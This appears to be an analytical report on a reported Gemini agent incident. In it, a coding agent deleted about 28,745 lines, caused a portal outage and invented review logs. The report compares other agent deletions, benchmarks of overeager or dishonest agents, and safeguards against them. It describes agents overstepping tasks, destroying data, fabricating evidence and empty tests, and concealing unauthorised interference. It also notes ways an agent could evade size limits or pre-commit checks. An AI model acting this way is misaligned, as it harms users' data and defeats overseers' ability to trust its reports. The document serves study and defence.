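### Evidence that would separate the explanations

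Repeating the portal task under controlled changes would test the three explanations more directly than questioning the agent.

| Change to the task | Confabulation | Letter of the rule | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rule requiring logs | Invented reviews still appear sometimes | Invented reviews disappear | Invented reviews appear when a change would be hard to justify |
| Show the agent that its build was cancelled | The recovery message becomes accurate | No clear prediction | The message may stay false |
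| Tell the agent that someone will check the build history | Little effect | Little effect | False claims become rarer or harder to detect |

The warning about a check is the least decisive of these, because it might also prompt a careless agent to look up the build status. Experimenters could also vary the pressure on the agent. *DecepEval* includes scenarios in which missing a deadline means failure and possible replacement. If false claims increased only under such pressure, that would be evidence of deception.

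The most useful evidence about the original incident is the order of events in the session transcript. It would show whether the agent opened the logging rule shortly before it created the three files, whether it started any subagents to consult, and whether it saw the word "cancelled" before it claimed the recovery. If the agent's written reasoning is available, a plan to make the changes look approved would be strong evidence of deception. The absence of such a plan would prove little, because models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced them.

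The timing of the logs matters for the same reason. If the agent wrote them before it deployed anything, they look like an attempt to satisfy the rule. If it wrote them after the portal went down, to show that reviewers had approved the change beforehand, they look much more like a cover-up.

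## Whether the failure was specific to Gemini

The developer reportedly returned to Claude Code, but that lowers the risk only if Claude Code is less likely than Gemini to go beyond its task, damage a live system or misreport its work. Individual incidents can show whether other companies' agents do these things, but estimating how often requires controlled tests or usage figures.

### Five other incidents

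In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. According to a Mashable report summarized on Slashdot, the command to create the folder probably failed without the agent noticing. The agent then moved the files to a folder that didn't exist, so each one took the missing folder's name and overwrote the one before, leaving only the last file. After several unsuccessful searches, the agent wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." Google didn't answer Mashable's request for comment.

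The same month, an agent from Replit, which sells a tool for building software from plain-language requests, deleted a customer's production database. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 records were lost during a deployment task. According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), the agent covered up bugs, produced fake data and claimed it couldn't restore the database. The customer then restored it with a rollback.

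The Antigravity user who lost a drive in late 2025 was building a program to rate and sort photos. Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* explains that the user asked the agent to clear the cache of the program's server, which was necessary to restart it. The agent ran its command on the root of the D: drive instead of the project folder and deleted everything on the drive, bypassing the Recycle Bin. The user had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. When questioned afterwards, the agent replied, "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that."

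The user accepted part of the blame, writing on Reddit that "the responsibility is shared" between a user who trusts such a tool and a company that builds it without guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. He also complained that nothing during setup had suggested any precautions. Google told The Register that it took such issues seriously and was "actively investigating", but did not comment on the wider problem. The deleted copies were permanently lost, as Windows Central reported, but most of the files had a backup on another drive, according to The Register.

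In April 2026, a Cursor agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted a database volume to "fix" it (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. Backups on the same volume were also lost, according to Qu and colleagues. The founder, Jer Crane, at first reported three months of reservations gone, but the company recovered its data two days later. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote, "you never asked me to delete anything". Mallett wrongly describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic. Anthropic supplied the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and another company supplied the harness.

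The Claude Code deletion of September 2026 happened during the last of 11 repair jobs, and InternetUA reports that the first ten went smoothly. The last job was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes. According to the Russian news report *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), an existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That script followed the copy's folder pointers into the live project and emptied the folders there.

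According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer identified the other 48,218 as live work. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that this took 103 seconds. The script also destroyed the local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The agent itself alerted the developer as soon as the script finished, telling them to stop and read because it had broken something. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

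| Incident | Task | Damage | Permissions | Recovery | What the agent said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Move files to a new folder | All but one file overwritten | Could move and overwrite files | None reported | Admitted the loss after several searches |
| Replit, July 2025 | Deployment | Over 1,200 records in a live database | Could change the live database | Rollback worked | Produced fake data and called recovery impossible |
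| Antigravity, late 2025 | Clear a server's cache | Contents of a drive | Ran commands without approval | Most files had a backup | Admitted the error when asked |
| Cursor, April 2026 | Routine task with a credential mismatch | Company database and its backups, 30-hour outage | Could delete a database volume without confirmation | Data back two days later | Listed the rules it had broken when asked |
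| Gemini portal, May 2026 | Login fix of about 70 lines | 28,745 lines in a pull request, 33-minute outage | Could deploy without asking | Manual rollback | Claimed the recovery and invented reviews |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Rebuild a test copy | 48,218 files and local Git history | Could run its own script on live files | None reported | Reported the damage at once |

All six accounts depend heavily on the word of the person who suffered the loss. The portal case is the weakest because its developer is anonymous.

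### Which features recur

The rows cover products from four vendors, and in every row the agent had wide permissions. That was almost inevitable, because an agent that can't reach anything valuable doesn't make the news. The pattern confirms that access is necessary for a disaster, but it doesn't show how many agents have the same access and never cause one.

Overreach also recurs, in two forms. Some agents did something the user had not asked for. The Cursor agent deleted a database that nobody had mentioned, and the portal's agent reportedly changed 340 files for a fix that needed three. Gemini CLI, Antigravity and Claude Code were doing roughly what the user had asked but got a location wrong. Telling an agent to stick to its task might help with the first kind of failure, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong files while trying to clear a cache.

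Models from several companies make mistakes about location. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the model had tried to point the variable that holds the home folder's location to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access and switched off its sandbox, which limits the files its commands can reach.

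Anthropic's models made much the same error the following month, so switching from Gemini would not have ruled out accidental deletions. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a home folder for a temporary backup and erased it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another case that month, in which the user was testing protections against this kind of loss.

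False reporting is much less common in the table. Only Replit's agent and the portal's agent reportedly invented evidence. Both earlier Google agents admitted what they had done, in extravagant terms, so the older cases don't suggest that Gemini tends to conceal damage.

The admissions are less reassuring than they look because most came only after the user had noticed the loss or asked about it. A user who can see that a drive is empty is unlikely to believe a denial. The portal's agent also reportedly admitted, when asked, that its reviews never took place. Claude Code differed in September because it disclosed the problem before the user raised it, but a single case can't establish that it usually does.

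### What Google published about Gemini 3.5 Flash

A vendor's own tests could show whether a model tends to take destructive actions or misreport its work. But the safety section of Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash is mostly about what the model writes in conversation.

The card compares 3.5 Flash with the earlier Gemini 3 Flash on five automated measures. Three track how often the model's answers break Google's content policies, and they changed by −3.9% for text, −2.6% for text in several languages and 0% for answers about images. The minus signs apparently mean fewer violations, since Google concludes that the new model did better on safety overall. The other two measures cover the tone of refusals, which improved by 8.9%, and unjustified refusals, which changed by 0.8%.

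Specialist teams also tried to provoke harmful output by hand, and Google reports no egregious concerns. For the most severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks, Google relied largely on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with extra cybersecurity testing. It judged 3.5 Flash unlikely to reach Google's danger thresholds.

These results cover how politely the model refuses requests, but none measures whether it deletes files it should keep, stays within a task or reports truthfully on what it has done. That gap is notable because Google recommends the model on the same card for coding and for "multi-week enterprise processes". Google may have run such tests without publishing them, and the card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for known limitations and to the 3.1 Pro card for risks.

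OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, already included an evaluation of whether the model preserves a user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives figures from a test in which a user's changes and data were in the way of a task, and the model had to complete it without overwriting them.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
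|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol, the newer flagship, did slightly worse than its predecessor on this test. The test is deliberately hard, so Sol's score of 0.83 doesn't mean that it destroys data in 17% of ordinary jobs. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users wanted, although it describes the absolute rates as low.

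The card came out on 9 July, and within a week OpenAI was explaining the deleted home folders. The published score gave users some warning but didn't prevent the accidents. Google published no comparable figure in May, so nobody can use the two companies' cards to decide whose model is more destructive.

### Tests across models

Independent researchers Qu and colleagues compared several agents on the same tasks, using 500 harmless-looking scenarios in which an agent could finish the job without touching anything off limits. In one, a user casually asks for a clean-up of a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old file holding the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. In the researchers' illustration of this scenario, three of four agents destroyed the passwords.

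The researchers ran four harnesses with approval prompts switched off and counted a run as "overeager" if the agent took any action outside its permitted scope. Three models from companies other than Google ran in all four harnesses, so the effect of the harness can be separated from that of the model.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
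| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands (open source) | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. The model was the same, so the harness accounts for the difference. Google's harness is in the middle of the table. The agents completed between about 70% and 75% of tasks in every harness, so OpenHands' low rate did not come from completing far fewer tasks.

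The rates are probably somewhat too high. People rechecked 50 runs and found that the automatic scoring had caught every real violation, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms. Almost all of the false alarms came from one type of scenario, and the gap between OpenHands and the others is too large for them to explain.

The wording of the request also mattered. On a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the request specified what the agent could touch, and in 15.8% when it didn't. The researchers chose these scenarios by hand, and the effect was much weaker in the larger, randomized set. The portal's developer had reportedly named eight functions in three files, which is a very clear boundary. If the account is accurate, the agent overstepped under conditions that should make overstepping less likely.

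Unrequested deletion in particular is the subject of a second benchmark. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, checked whether files had vanished from a project that the agent had no instruction to remove. On tasks that involved deleting files or moving code between them, the order of the models depended on the harness:

| Model | Unrequested deletions in smolagents | Unrequested deletions in OpenHands |
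|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen-Coder-30B | 17.5% | 8.5% |

Whether Gemini deletes more files than other models depends on the harness. In tests with smolagents, an open-source harness, Gemini was the safest of the three models, but in OpenHands it tied with GPT-5 as the least safe.

The same benchmark includes tasks closer to the login fix, in which the agent has to write one missing function. Unrequested deletions almost never happened in these tasks. The highest rate for any combination was 0.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash in OpenHands. A deletion as large as the one the portal's developer described would therefore be very unusual for such a task, even for an older Gemini model. This makes it more plausible that something unusual in the project, such as the rule pack, contributed, or that the developer's account is incomplete.

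The evidence on honesty is less favourable to Google. *TensorBench* (2026) had coding agents extend a piece of mathematical software and examined the tests they added. Gemini 3.1 added at least one empty test, which passes without checking anything, in 17.9% of its runs. Its overall rate of cheating was 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for Claude 4.7 and between 0 and 0.5% for three versions of OpenAI's Codex. Alibaba's Qwen3 had the highest rate, at 17%. Like the consultation logs, an empty test makes it look as if somebody has checked the work.

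Intelligibberish's *Gemini Leads AI Models in Violating Safety Constraints* (2026) summarizes a benchmark that pressured agents to break a rule to hit a target. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest violation rate, at 71.4%. The violations included inventing rest periods in safety logs, which is similar to inventing reviews. When the researchers later asked Gemini to judge its own conduct, it identified its unethical actions as unethical 72.7% of the time, so ignorance of the rule can't explain most of them. However, the scenarios gave agents a strong reason to cheat, which a login fix doesn't obviously do.

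*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash itself in a set of simulations. In one, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had objected to an experiment, but its managers had decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.5 Flash interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs but told the team each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same in 11 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Only one other model hid anything, and it did so once.

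The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is striking, but it is weak evidence about which company's models are safest. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models, and they refined the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could have made that model look worse. The work also appeared on the research blog of Anthropic, a Google competitor. 3.5 Flash showed no concealment in 20 runs, which is mildly encouraging, although its true rate could still be more than one in ten.

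In the research on false success reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom disclosed that it had left files unread. Together with these tests, that gives some reason to think that Google's larger models of early 2026 misreported their work more than their main rivals did. The tests don't show that Google's models were also more prone to destructive actions. Most of the tests used Pro models, while the portal's developer was probably using Flash, which behaved quite differently from 3.1 Pro in the one simulation that included both.

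Google's later models may be better. O'Shei (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*, relays Google DeepMind's results for a model announced in October 2026. Successful cheating on Terminal-Bench 4.0 fell to zero, and the model made half as many unsupported claims as Gemini 4 Argon, released earlier that month. O'Shei doesn't give Argon's rate of unsupported claims, so the halving is hard to interpret. But both results measure how honestly agents work, which the May card didn't cover.

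Google's safety documents have also grown. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a part on "AI control" (monitoring and preventing harmful actions by the model) and others on independent testing. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists two further Flash models, 3.7 and 3.8, between the portal's model and Argon. Most of these tests therefore used different models from the ones a developer would be choosing among at the end of 2026.

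### A count of 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful count of such incidents. It covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The count excludes duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

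Of the 290 reports, 158 describe actual harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and then reviewed its labels and refined the definitions. The portal case came too late to be counted, as did the Cursor and Claude Code incidents.

| Product | Reports |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97 |
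| Codex | 61 |
| Cursor | 37 |
| Gemini | 32 |
| Copilot | 28 |
| Eight others | 35 |

Gemini accounts for 11% of the reports and Claude Code for a third. Like any list of incidents, this one can't be used to rank the agents, so it doesn't show that the developer's switch was a mistake. It does rule out the idea that destructive agents are mainly Google's problem.

The causes were just as widely spread. Zhong and colleagues found a fault in the model in 168 reports and a fault in the harness in 218, and many reports involved both. In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files when the user had asked to archive them. In 50 reports it pursued the right goal but went too far, which is the closest match to the portal's pull request. It ignored instructions in 38 reports, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instructions from a long session.

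The count also includes what agents did after causing harm. Where the reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% apologized, and 11% "lied", in the researchers' word, for example by generating fake test results or making up recovery steps. The portal's invented reviews would belong in the last group, a reaction that was uncommon but hardly unique to one product.

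The percentages make the first and last groups look more distinct than they are. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file, and the researchers cite this as an example of an agent that didn't know what it had done. The portal agent's recovery message could fall into either group, depending on whether the agent had seen that the developer cancelled its build.

### Why viral cases cannot rank vendors

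The number of public reports about a product depends on three things:

reports = sessions × chance of a failure per session × chance that a failure becomes public

Comparing vendors requires their failure rates, but a list of incidents gives only the number of reported failures. Zhong and colleagues count about three times as many reports for Claude Code as for Gemini. If people used both equally and were equally likely to report failures, Claude Code would fail about three times as often. If Claude Code instead had five times as many sessions, its failure rate would be about 40% lower than Gemini's. Neither company has published the session counts needed to compare the rates.

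The chance that a failure becomes public also varies between products. Most of the 290 reports came from GitHub, so a product whose users file bugs on GitHub will appear in the sample more often than one whose users write to a private support desk. Developers are more likely to post about a failure than hobbyists who don't know where to report one.

Drama matters even more to which failures get attention. A deleted drive makes a better story than a hundred slightly oversized pull requests, especially if the agent confesses. Almost every famous case includes a quotable confession, which probably makes apologetic agents look more common than they are. Agents apologized in 21% of the cases with a known reaction in the systematic count, compared with four of the six cases in the table above.

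The same bias hides false reports that go undetected. If an agent invents a review and nobody checks, nobody posts about it. Zhong and colleagues found that 83% of users noticed the harm immediately and 10% only later. In the remaining cases, the affected user never noticed and security researchers reported the problem. The portal's invented reviews were discovered because an outage had given the developer a reason to look. So the rarity of false records among public incidents is weak evidence that they are rare in practice, for Gemini or any other model.

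Official-looking databases don't remove these biases, because many of them start from the news. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its summary, marked on the page as AI-generated, describes significant losses affecting "users globally" and cites an article to justify the label "incident". OpenAI spoke of a "handful" of cases. The Decoder reports that two developers had complained publicly before OpenAI responded. These descriptions could all be accurate, but none of them shows how often the failure occurs.

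The user in *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, later added that Antigravity had begun wiping the entire project, with both the Fast and the Pro model. *To the Google Gemini Safety & Alignment Team*, another post there, describes an agent that ran into a camera error on a small home computer, shut down the computer's audio services and overwrote a working program without a backup. These posts make it more believable that a Gemini agent deleted working code in May, but they also don't show how often such failures happen.

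The vendors could calculate a failure rate. Their harnesses handle every command, so a company could count the sessions in which an agent deleted, say, more than a hundred files and the user restored them within an hour. If the companies agreed on what to count and published that number with the total number of sessions, developers would learn more than they could from any collection of Reddit posts. The count would still exclude the invented reviews, because a user doesn't undo a record that looks genuine.

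## Whether ordinary safeguards would have prevented the outage

A pull request deleted far too much code, and a routing change took the portal down. These were separate problems, so a safeguard can stop one and miss the other. The table covers the session from when the rule pack was installed to the recovery, assuming the retellings are accurate about the main events.

| Safeguard | Oversized pull request | Outage | Main cost |
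|---|---|---|---|
| Read installed rule files | Possibly prevented | Possibly prevented | Minutes to hours of reading |
| Limit the files the agent may edit | Prevented | Prevented if the routing file was off limits | More questions when a fix spreads |
| Limit the size of a change | Stopped | Missed | False alarms on real clean-ups |
| Require human review | Probably stopped | Probably missed | Delay, and often a second person |
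| Test on a staging copy | Possibly caught | Caught if the copy used the live routing | A second set of services |
| Check that the named service exists | Missed | Caught if the name was invented | Seconds per deployment |
| Give the agent no deployment rights | Missed | Prevented unless the developer deployed the error | Deploying by hand |
| Check the live site and roll back automatically | Missed | Cut to a few minutes | Occasional needless rollbacks |

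### Before the agent writes any code

The first chance to intervene came when the developer installed the package. Anyone who read its rules would have found instructions to skip approval and deploy every successful build, which is reason enough to remove them. But the larger packs install hundreds of files, and few people will read them all. Searching the files for "deploy" and "approval" takes a minute, although some of these rules were reportedly in Vietnamese, so an English search could have missed the relevant ones.

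Checking where a package comes from is quicker. *How to Set Up Google Antigravity IDE Safely (2026)* (2026), a guide from the IT services firm ITECS, tells readers to download Antigravity from Google's page and verify the publisher's signature. A developer with that habit would have noticed that the npm package did not come from Google. Removing the pack might not have prevented the portal outage, because the developer would still have had to spot the wrong service name before approving the deployment.

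Limiting which files the agent could edit would have taken little effort, because the developer already knew that the fix belonged in three files. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept* explains that, as of October 2026, each Antigravity permission rule names an action and a target. For example, "write_file(src/)" on the allow list lets the agent write to the src folder, and a similar entry on the deny list could protect firebase.json, which sets the routing.

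A reply in *AI Code Generation Gone Wrong*, a thread on Google's developer forum, suggests a simpler way to protect stable code: list it in a file named .geminiignore. This may offer less protection than it seems to. Agentpedia withdrew its template for a similar file, .antigravityignore, because Google's documentation doesn't describe that file as a security boundary. An agent with command-line access can also delete a file without using its editing tool, so a useful limit has to cover commands too.

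Limiting the agent to files listed in advance slows the work more when the developer doesn't understand the problem well. Someone who doesn't know why logins fail can't list the right files, so the agent will keep stopping to ask for more.

### A limit of ten times the expected size

Suppose the developer had used a rule that stops any change more than ten times larger than expected:

lines added + lines deleted > 10 × expected lines

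The developer expected about 70 lines, so the limit would have been 700. The pull request had 29,145 lines, about 42 times that limit. The table applies the same rule to the routing change and to a hypothetical clean-up in which a developer deliberately removes an unused shop template of 28,745 lines.

| Change | Expected lines | Limit | Actual lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request for the login fix | 70 | 700 | 29,145 | Stopped |
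| Routing change | 70 | 700 | 2 | Allowed |
| Clean-up with a good estimate | 25,000 | 250,000 | 28,745 | Allowed |
| Clean-up with a poor estimate | 2,000 | 20,000 | 28,745 | Stopped |

The clean-up and the reported deletion remove the same number of lines, but the rule treats them differently because it compares each with what the developer wanted. This is an advantage over a fixed limit, which would have to block both or allow both. The poor estimate produces a false alarm, but a fairly useful one, since a developer who expected to remove 2,000 lines should probably check the list of deleted folders before going ahead.

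No sensible size limit would have stopped the routing change, which edited a single line and so counts as two changed lines, one deleted and one added. This safeguard would therefore have caught the mass deletion that made the headlines, but not the failure that visitors to the portal noticed.

An agent could also get past the rule by spreading the same deletion over 42 commits of fewer than 700 lines each, so the check has to add up everything since the task began. The developer has to supply the estimate, because an agent could set its own at 30,000. A multiple of ten is also generous for large jobs, since an estimate of 5,000 lines would allow 50,000. A separate limit on deleted files would help in those cases.

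A short script can count the deleted lines. Google's *Vibecode and Secure an AI Agent Lifecycle with Antigravity and TDD* teaches developers to run checks automatically before each commit and before an agent's actions. An agent can use a standard Git option to skip a check on the developer's computer, so the check developers rely on should run on GitHub's servers.

### Review, staging and the service name

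A human reviewer would easily have noticed the deletions in the pull request, because the page shows the number of deleted lines at the top. The routing change is much harder to catch because it replaces one plausible service name with another. A reviewer who didn't know the names of the portal's Cloud Run services from memory would probably approve it. Review also can't stop the change if the agent publishes it directly with "firebase deploy".

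Required review is awkward for a developer who works alone. If the agent uses the developer's account, the developer counts as the author of its pull requests, and GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own. Giving the agent its own account solves this and makes its commits easier to find later. In a team, the drawback is mostly the wait for review.

A staging copy is a private duplicate of the site for trying out changes. Loading the login page there would have produced the 404 error before any visitor saw it, if the copy used the same routing file as the live site. But many staging copies have their own service names, and testing "customer-portal-staging" doesn't check the name that the live site will use. Staging might also have caught the deletions if the portal needed the deleted code, but if that code was an unused template, the copy would have worked without it.

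A script can easily check that the named service exists by fetching the list of Cloud Run services and looking for the right name in the right region. Firebase's built-in check apparently didn't stop this change, though, so a better test is to send a request through the new routing and look for something specific on the page, such as the login form. That would catch a service that exists but serves the wrong content.

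### Deployment rights and automatic rollback

Removing the agent's ability to deploy would have been the most direct way to prevent the outage, because that safeguard doesn't depend on the model, the rule pack or a quick decision by the developer. The agent would have prepared the routing change and stopped. The developer could still have deployed the mistake, but when the errors began, they would have known what had just changed.

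*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar case, in which Claude Code destroyed a live database. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer involved, said that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion.

One way to take away an agent's ability to deploy code is to give it a list of forbidden commands. An example in the documentation for Fuchsia, Google's operating-system project, blocks an agent from running "git push upstream main", which would send commits straight to the main code. The portal's developer could have blocked "firebase deploy" in the same way, but a script with a different name could run the same deployment without matching the blocked command.

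The forum thread *Terminal allow list doesn't work?* shows how easily a command list can miss a variant. A user had approved a build tool in advance, but Antigravity kept asking for permission because the agent typed the command differently at different times. A missed variant is more serious on a list of forbidden commands, because the command runs instead of requiring an extra click.

The other way is to keep the deployment credentials out of the agent's reach, which blocks every variant at once. The agent should also have no permission to push to a branch that deploys automatically. The developer then has to run each deployment and can't have the agent repair failed ones overnight. For a small portal that deploys a few times a day, running the deployments is a few minutes' work.

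Automatic rollback wouldn't have prevented the outage, but it would have made it much shorter. A program that requested the login page every minute and restored the previous version after three failures in a row would have acted at about minute 3, and the portal might have been back by minute 4 instead of minute 33. The program would have had to use the public address, because a health check inside the Cloud Run container could have passed throughout the outage.

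Automatic rollback can also remove a good version because of a brief network fault, and it can't undo database changes. Under this rule pack, the agent had orders to retry failed deployments, so it might have put the faulty version straight back. To prevent this, the rollback program would have needed to block new deployments until the developer had looked at the problem.

### What the developer recommended

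The retellings contain more of the developer's diagnosis than advice. Bondarev reports that the developer blamed the package, which implied that others should check what they install. The developer's return to Claude Code was also, in effect, a recommendation. it-daily calls for sandboxes, human approval and isolated deployment, but attributes the warning to unnamed industry observers, not to the developer.

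Checking packages is the more useful of the two lessons, because a different agent with the same credentials could still have published a wrong service name. The developer's decision during the outage to cancel the agent's build and restore the portal by hand was sounder than the later change of tools, because it took the agent out of the repair.

### Antigravity's permission settings in May 2026

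Nobody has established which harness the developer used. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software industry newsletter, reports that Google removed support for Gemini 3.5 Flash from Gemini CLI as it moved users to Antigravity's command-line version. This makes it less likely that the developer used Gemini CLI and more likely that they used Antigravity, though they could have used another company's tool.

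Google changed Antigravity's settings several times in 2026, so a guide from the autumn is misleading about May.

| Period or version | Main choices |
|---|---|
| Older settings page | Commands: Off, Auto or Turbo |
| Version 1 by late February | Commands: included Request Review and Always Proceed |
| Set-up screen as of 6 May | Secure, Review-driven, Agent-driven or Custom |
| Version 2.0, from 19 May | A security preset that can differ for each project |
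| Version 2.23, from 12 October | Request Review, Default, Auto or Turbo |

The set-up screen is the closest description of the agent's settings from before the incident. According to *Google Antigravity*, the recommended Review-driven option made the agent ask before running commands, while the Agent-driven option let it run every command and never ask for a review. A developer who had followed the recommendation should have seen a prompt before "firebase deploy" ran.

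The recommendation was not always so strict. An undated walkthrough by the consultancy Altamira shows Agent-assisted as the recommended preset, which prompts the user only when the agent needs approval. Someone who installed Antigravity with that version of the setup screen and followed its recommendation could have ended up with fewer prompts.

The release of version 2.0 one day before the incident complicates the question further. The Context's *Google Antigravity 2.0* (2026) says that users who received the automatic update could also keep the older editor. According to Google's tutorial, each project in the new version inherits the general permissions unless the developer overrides them. The developer could therefore have had either version on 20 May, and the settings could have differed between them.

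In the forum thread *Antigravity 2.0.3*, users complained that the new "Agent Security" setting kept returning to "Full Access" after they had chosen something stricter. Another user found the stricter choice in the saved settings, so the fault was probably only in the display. Users still could not tell from the screen how much freedom the agent had.

Some of the older settings could have given the rule pack more influence than a text file should have. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings* describes an "Auto" setting that lets the agent decide whether to run a command without asking. If the same model that reads the rule files makes that decision, a rule such as "never ask for approval" could influence it. Agentpedia's March guide instead describes a separate safety classifier, which would be harder to influence. Plan review had a similar weakness because, by Google's description, it took effect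 when the agent decided to request a review.

Under a strict setting, the harness makes the decision, so the rule should have had no such effect. A machine-written page from August 2026, also titled *Google Antigravity*, says permissions are stored outside the project so that a repository can't expand its own permissions. If that was already true in May and the pack did loosen the settings, it most likely did so through its installer, which would have run with the developer's access and could have changed files anywhere in the home folder.

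Tightening the settings during the outage would also have had a delayed effect. Google notes that a change applies only to new messages, so an agent in the middle of a response continues under the old setting, and stopping it is safer.

### Whether people read what they approve

The main objection to approval prompts and required review is that people approve things without reading them. Developers reportedly did so in many of the similar cases that it-daily mentions. Google's tutorial for the Antigravity editor says that a user can accept or reject all changes "without looking into details".

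The number of prompts explains much of this. Agentpedia estimates that a routine feature with a database change, a few new files and some tests requires 15 to 20 approvals. A developer who gives the agent five such tasks a day answers up to 100 prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, the developer sees one about every ten working days. By then, after hundreds of harmless prompts, clicking "yes" has become a habit. Agentpedia also repeats a claim that some developers click 200 times in a session, but acknowledges having no primary source for it.

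Some people use browser-style extensions, listed on Agentpedia, that press Antigravity's approval buttons for them. Some of these extensions also press "Always Allow", which can make one careless approval permanent. Faulty settings gave people another reason to install them. In *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect* (2026), a user reported in February that Antigravity still asked for approval every time, even though they had turned it off for commands.

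There is better data on what happens to AI-written code once it reaches a reviewer. Nolan collects several results from 2025 and early 2026:

- In a July 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud company, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them. Among junior engineers the figure was 17%.
- CodeRabbit, which sells code review, examined 470 pull requests and reported in December 2025 that the AI-written ones had about 1.7 times as many issues as those written by people.
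- The evaluator METR found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a well-known coding test.

The Fastly figures are hard to interpret. Senior engineers also shipped nearly two and a half times as much AI-written code as junior ones, so they had more to fix. Junior engineers may have spent less time on corrections because they missed the mistakes. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in finding problems that a review would catch. All three results concern models older than those available at the end of 2026.

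METR's result is the most relevant because its reviewers rejected work that had already passed a test, which shows that careful human review can catch problems that tests miss. But it is hard to get people to review code that carefully every day. An Amazon engineer who spoke to Nolan anonymously said that colleagues rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". Google's *Supercharge Code Quality* also acknowledges that when developers work quickly, code that functions gets approved without a thorough security review.

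None of these figures measures how often people accept approval prompts, and a high rate wouldn't prove carelessness anyway, because most requests should be approved. It would be more useful to know how often people reject the requests they should reject. An experimenter could measure this by inserting a few harmless but clearly wrong requests into an ordinary working day.

The objection that developers will click through prompts is strong when every command triggers one, but much weaker for a prompt that appears once a month with the text "This change deletes 28,745 lines. You expected about 70." A developer could still click through that, but would have to ignore a specific and surprising number. The objection doesn't apply to safeguards that need no decision at the time, such as withholding credentials from the agent or rolling back changes automatically.

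### What the vendors offered instead

Vendors have largely accepted that people won't read hundreds of prompts, and have tried to reduce the number. One approach is to let a model screen the agent's actions. According to Agentpedia, Antigravity's Auto preset, released in October 2026, lets commands run in a sandbox and has a separate agent review those that need to leave it. Commands that look risky or irreversible still go to the user. Cursor has a similar feature, Auto-review, and its documentation suggests that users describe in plain English what they always want to check, such as every command that touches their Amazon cloud account.

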